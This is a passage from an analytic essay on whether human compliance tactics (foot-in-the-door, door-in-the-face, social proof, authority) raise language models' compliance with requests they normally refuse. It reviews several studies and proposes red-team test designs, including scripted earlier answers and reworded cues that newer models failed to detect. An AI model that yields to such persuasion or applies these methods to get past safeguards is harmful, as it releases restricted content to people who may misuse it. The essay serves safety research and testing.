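| Commitment | 47 | 83 | +36 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23 | 45 | +22 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | +19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | +10 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | +9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | +7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | +7 |

In the published examples, only commitment involves a sequence of requests. The user first asks about a related but less restricted substance, the assistant answers in full, and the user then makes the target request. In the control, the user makes the target request directly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes the first answer as scripted, so the history contained a helpful reply whether or not the model would have given one. On GPT-5 mini, the share of replies that weren't refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8%.

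Meincke and colleagues call these responses "parahuman". Their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), defines the word as acting in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. A parahuman model behaves "as if" it felt shame or wanted to fit in, but the researchers don't claim that it feels anything. The term therefore describes the effect, and perhaps the conditions that produce it, but not the mechanism.

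The case for it is strong. Psychologists had described all seven principles before language models existed, and compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly in 19. Even if the 21 results count as only seven independent tests, one per principle, all seven would show an increase by chance only once in 128 times. The models also came from three companies that train them differently.

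In an interview for Dolan's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026), Meincke and Shapiro said that a model became more likely to do something when told that a survey of people recommended it, but a survey of AIs had no effect. They also said that compliance fell sharply when a model detected a persuasion tactic, as it can in people. Some models named the tactic in their written reasoning. A general tendency to follow any suggestion in the prompt would explain neither observation. The interview gives no rates for either, so it's hard to judge how reliable they are.

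Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. The explanation they find most plausible is that training text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, returning favours and following through on commitments, and that models learn these patterns along with the language. Human raters then strengthen these patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. If so, the models have learned what people tend to do without necessarily acquiring people's reasons for doing it.

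### What else could explain the commitment result?

Unlike its control, the commitment prompt includes an earlier turn on a closely related subject, with a full answer that shows the expected format and level of detail. Any of these differences, rather than commitment, could have raised compliance.

An earlier answered turn probably doesn't raise compliance by itself. In Jordan's experiment, a harmless first question lowered compliance on the same version of GPT-5 mini, though with a different kind of request. A more serious rival explanation is that the model continues a pattern. One detailed chemistry answer in a transcript may make another more likely. Similarly, long prompts full of invented exchanges can raise compliance, even though the model never agreed to anything in them.

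The conditions under which foot-in-the-door works in people also fit poorly here. The technique needs a prosocial topic, and instructions for making a regulated drug are not one. The second request also came from the same user immediately after the first. This arrangement backfired for Chartrand and colleagues, but not for some other experimenters. The mismatch isn't decisive, but it doesn't support the claim that the conditions transfer.

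The effect also differs in size. By the formula in the previous section, a rise from 47% to 83% is a correlation of about .38, more than twice the .17 found in people under optimal conditions. A model that merely imitated human behaviour should show an effect about as large as people do.

Another problem is that compliance rates for the control prompts range from 19% to 57%, though none of these prompts was meant to use a principle. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle. In the preliminary study, which tested GPT-4o mini, the seven controls for a single chemistry request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Wording with no obvious persuasive purpose can evidently change a model's answer a great deal, so a difference between two prompts need not come from the principle one of them was written to express.

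The remedy is to write many prompts for each principle. Each row of the table pools 18,000 conversations, which would put the margin of error for commitment at about 1.3 points if they were independent. But that margin applies to one pair of prompts, adapted to six substances and run on three models. It doesn't include the variation that would come from another researcher wording the same principle differently.

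The prompts also weren't a random selection of ways to persuade. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that they had to make some cues less obvious because the newer models detected the original versions. That is reasonable for testing whether a principle can work, but it makes 21 positive results out of 21 less surprising, and 51.3% isn't the success rate of a typical attempt at persuasion.

Three models are too few to support Meincke and colleagues' statement that this is "a property of LLMs as a class", and all three are among the smaller, cheaper models their companies offer. The retreat, another technique from the same research on people, helped on some models and backfired on others, including Haiku 4.5.

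The trend over time is unclear too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that newer models appear harder to sway, since persuasion's average effect on compliance fell from about 40 percentage points in the preliminary study to 16 in the main one. But the preliminary study used different prompts and included a milder request, for an insult. A better comparison is the pilot that repeated the preliminary study on the larger GPT-4o. After the researchers excluded cases in which the prompts always or never worked, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%. Both models are from 2024, so this shows only that the effect varies between models, not that it is weakening over time.

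### Does a model have anything like a self-image?

The usual explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that granting a small favour changes how people see themselves. In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave the same explanation for the success of staged requests on early models, but they didn't test it.

Either the character that a developer trained into a model or the transcript, which records what the assistant has said so far, could serve as the model's self-image. The character is stored in the weights and stays the same throughout a conversation, so any change in "self-image" between the first request and the second has to come from the transcript. Such a change also ends with the conversation, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect in people can persist when the second request comes two weeks after the first.

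Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this mechanism in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o, now an old model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge when rating him, but the ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

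This shift could occur without any self-image, because favourable text in the transcript tends to lead to more favourable text. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect. To separate it from consistency, they ran 900 more conversations in which the prompt either ordered a particular essay or told GPT-4o it could choose freely, while hinting at which essay would be more useful. In people, such essays change attitudes mainly when the writer feels free to refuse. The gap between the ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was 3.2 standard deviations without a choice and 4.2 with one. Differences in essay quality didn't explain the increase.

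Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has an analogue of a human self. Their result is good evidence that choice matters in GPT-4o as well as in people, but it's weaker evidence for a self. Most of the shift in ratings occurred without any choice, which is unusual in people, and they acknowledge that this may be a context window effect. The effect of choice could also come from patterns in text. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of the writer's opinion than one written to order, so a model that had learned this pattern would give more extreme ratings after a "free" choice.

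In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers, and that such effects don't require a self. The range of Meincke and colleagues' control prompts supports the first point. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they offer new data against the context window explanation.

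An experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of consistency. Wang and Koch gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They then inserted a position that the model had not taken and attributed it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. The position generally influenced the models more when it was presented as their own earlier answer. The content was the same in each case, so whether a model is told the position is its own must matter as well.

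The models were being consistent with something they had never said, so the effect can't come from an earlier decision, only from the label in the transcript that attributes the statement to them. It resembles the human wish to be consistent, but a model could have learned it without any such wish, because speakers in ordinary text usually stick to what they have said.

A red team could apply the same idea to requests. Suppose the assistant for the detective novel reveals a small secret, the name of a thief in chapter three, before the tester asks who sank the ferry. In a second version, the tester quotes the same answer about the thief but says it came from a different assistant. If asking about the ferry directly succeeds 5% of the time, and the two versions succeed 40% and 38% of the time, the content of the earlier answer explains nearly all of the gain. Rates of 40% and 8% would suggest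 that it matters whose answer it was. Quoting the answer puts it in a user message, which might also change the result, so the tester should also compare two quoted versions, one attributed to this assistant and one to another.

The experiments on payment suggest a more direct test of self-perception. An order could replace the payment, because it too gives an outside reason for the favour. A tester could have the user either order the assistant to answer the first question or leave it free to decline, with the same stored reply in both versions. If self-perception is at work, the effect should be larger after the free choice. As with the essays, a learned text pattern might produce the same difference, so a positive result would show that the condition transfers but not which mechanism is responsible. If the two versions had equal effects, self-perception would become much less plausible.

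Psychologists have also proposed explanations other than self-image. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) lists three from the original foot-in-the-door study, one of which is that people who have granted a small request can no longer refuse a similar one by saying that they never do such things. This explanation doesn't depend on feelings and may suit models better than the others. An assistant that has named the thief would contradict itself if it refused to name the culprit on the grounds that it never reveals the plot. It could still refuse on the grounds that the ending is special, so a tester could vary which reason the system prompt gives and check whether the effect disappears when the reason is that the ending is special.

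### Obligation, guilt, fatigue and reputation

If door-in-the-face works through reciprocal concession, a model could have learned a similar pattern of exchange from text. Jordan's experiment hints at this, because retreating from a related request worked better than following an unrelated refusal. A tester could copy the human experiments that changed the requester by keeping both requests and having the user attribute the first one to a colleague. If the gain remained, an obligation to the requester would be an unlikely explanation.

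The conditions that determine whether door-in-the-face works on people don't carry over well to chat assistants either. In people, the technique needs a prosocial topic. Jordan asked for a negative verdict on an institution, yet the technique still raised Opus 5's compliance more than it raised the students' in the original zoo-trip experiment. The technique also backfires in people when the opening request is excessive. Jordan says it backfired on three models without such a request, but that is debatable, because Jordan's opening request asked the model to insult anyone who disagreed with its ranking.

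Guilt is harder to find in a model. Assistants learn in training to apologise when they refuse, and the apology stays in the transcript, where it might make a helpful reply more likely. If so, replacing "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" with an equally long refusal without an apology should reduce compliance with the next request. Guilt also fades with time in people, but a pause doesn't change the text a model reads. If guilt were the cause, any refusal should increase later compliance, but an unrelated refusal lowered it on five of Jordan's nine models.

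Perceptual contrast is a more natural candidate because it doesn't require emotion. A tester could reuse the 1975 control in which people only heard the large request described. If only describing the large request to a model worked as well as having the model refuse it, contrast would explain the effect better than obligation or guilt.

Fatigue has no direct counterpart in chat assistants, because a model's weights don't change during a conversation and a pause wouldn't affect its next reply. A long transcript might still have a similar effect by putting more text between the system prompt and the target request. Repeating the system prompt just before the target request would help test this. If that restored the safeguards, distance from the instructions would be a likely cause.

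People also protect their reputation, which may partly explain why the low-ball works. An assistant in a new conversation normally has no past or future dealings with the user to protect, but it could behave similarly because raters have rewarded it for replies that look cooperative. Adapting the human experiments in which the requester interrupted people before they could say yes, a tester could place an open model's agreement in either its hidden reasoning or its visible reply. Reputation should matter only when the user can read the agreement, whereas consistency with the model's own text should matter in both cases.

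### Models have read about the experiments

A model may reproduce a psychological effect because its training text describes the experiment and its result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by running classic experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content.

In the conformity experiment, several scripted participants gave the same obviously wrong answer before the model replied. About a third of people go along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never did when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83.3% of the time in the textbook version and 39.2% of the time with invented content. It sometimes gave the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. Two Llama models stayed close to zero whether or not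 the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment may have worked as an instruction to conform, so the result doesn't prove that gpt-oss-120B was recalling it.

Naming the experiment raised conformity, while the models Meincke and colleagues tested complied less when they detected a persuasion tactic. Recognition can therefore make a model more or less likely to go along. To test whether a sequence of requests works because the model recognizes it, a tester could name the technique in the system prompt of one version and use unfamiliar wording and topics in another.

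Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. People who have invested are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but the model showed no such effect. This counts against the idea that models acquire a general human tendency to stick to earlier commitments, though the test covered only one model and didn't involve requests.

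### What has no human counterpart

Techniques that help a requester recover from a refusal, such as door-in-the-face, matter less in practice with chat assistants than with people. If an assistant with memory off refuses a request, the user can open a new conversation and start again, whereas a psychologist can't erase a participant's memory.

Restarting also lets a tester repeat an identical conversation as often as the budget allows. The tester can then estimate how likely the model is to agree to each request, whereas an experimenter can ask a person for a favour for the first time only once, and so learns only whether that person agreed. But a thousand runs of one model are closer to a thousand answers from one participant than to a sample of a thousand people, so they don't show how another model would respond.

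Testers can also edit a model's conversation history. In a study of how doing a first favour affects people, some participants may refuse the favour, which complicates the comparison. With a model, testers can avoid this problem by inserting the favour into every transcript, but this has the same drawbacks as other frozen replies.

The effects can also reverse when the model changes. The zoo-trip result still held after 45 years, but the retreat had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same month. Companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one version may no longer apply by the time it is published. Changing the system prompt can also change the result. When Bose named the conformity experiment and added one sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, conformity on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.4% to 46.2% in the textbook version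 but reached only 3.8% with invented content.

### Which parts transfer?

| Procedure | In people | In models | Effect | Conditions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Small increase, mainly for prosocial requests | 47% to 83% on three models (Meincke and colleagues) | Yes, on the models tested | Doubtful: no prosocial topic needed | Unknown |
| Door-in-the-face | Small increase, mainly for prosocial requests | Up on four of nine models, down on three (Jordan) | Depends on the model | Partly: a related retreat does better than an unrelated refusal | Unknown |
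| Low-ball | Increase of about 20 points | Not tested in these studies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Essay for one side | Attitudes shift, mainly after a free choice | Large shift on GPT-4o, larger after a "free choice" (Lehr and colleagues) | Yes, but much larger | Partly: also shifts without a choice | Disputed |
| Unanimous wrong answers | About a third conform | Near zero, except on one of three models when told the experiment's name (Bose) | Not without the name | No sign of it | Probably different |
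| Sunk cost | More likely to continue | No difference on gpt-oss-120B (Bose) | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The column for mechanisms contains no "yes", partly because few experiments could show that a mechanism carries over, and partly because behaviour alone may never be enough to show it. Even a model that responded to every condition exactly as people do could have learned the whole pattern from descriptions of people.

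### What a tester can take from research on people

Research on people is a good source of hypotheses. For example, the size of the steps might matter, since the low-ball seems to fail when the terms get much worse. Wang and Koch found something similar in models' moral judgements. Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when an argument supported a position one or two points from their own on a seven-point scale, but only 7% to 24% when the position was at least four points away. The pattern largely disappeared with factual questions, and only testing can show whether it applies to refusals.

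The control conditions are even more useful, because psychologists designed them to rule out explanations that red-teamers also need to rule out. A red team can use harmless requests to copy the two small requests in a row from the Cologne replication, as well as the changes of requester, and run each design hundreds of times.

Testers shouldn't assume that effect sizes from human studies carry over to chat assistants. The pooled effect of door-in-the-face in people is at most about 15 percentage points, but Opus 5 gained 36.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23.0.

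Rankings of techniques don't carry over either, even from one experiment on models to another. On GPT-5 mini, commitment raised compliance by 33.1 points in Meincke and colleagues' experiment and the retreat raised it by 5.2 in Jordan's, but the experiments used different requests and defined compliance differently. Jordan adds that door-in-the-face ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons, one of which put it into a single message with no actual refusal. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles.

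Inference from models to people is weaker still. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave 14 psychology studies to GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They could analyse only eight as planned, and three of those reproduced the original finding. In the other six, the model gave the same answer to a key question almost every time. In one, for example, it answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of 1,030 runs, which left no liberal group for comparison.

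Newer models may give more varied answers, but a successful replication would still be hard to interpret. A model might reproduce the billboard experiment because people really behave that way or because textbooks describe the result. A model trained on those textbooks could reproduce the finding just as well if it were a fluke.
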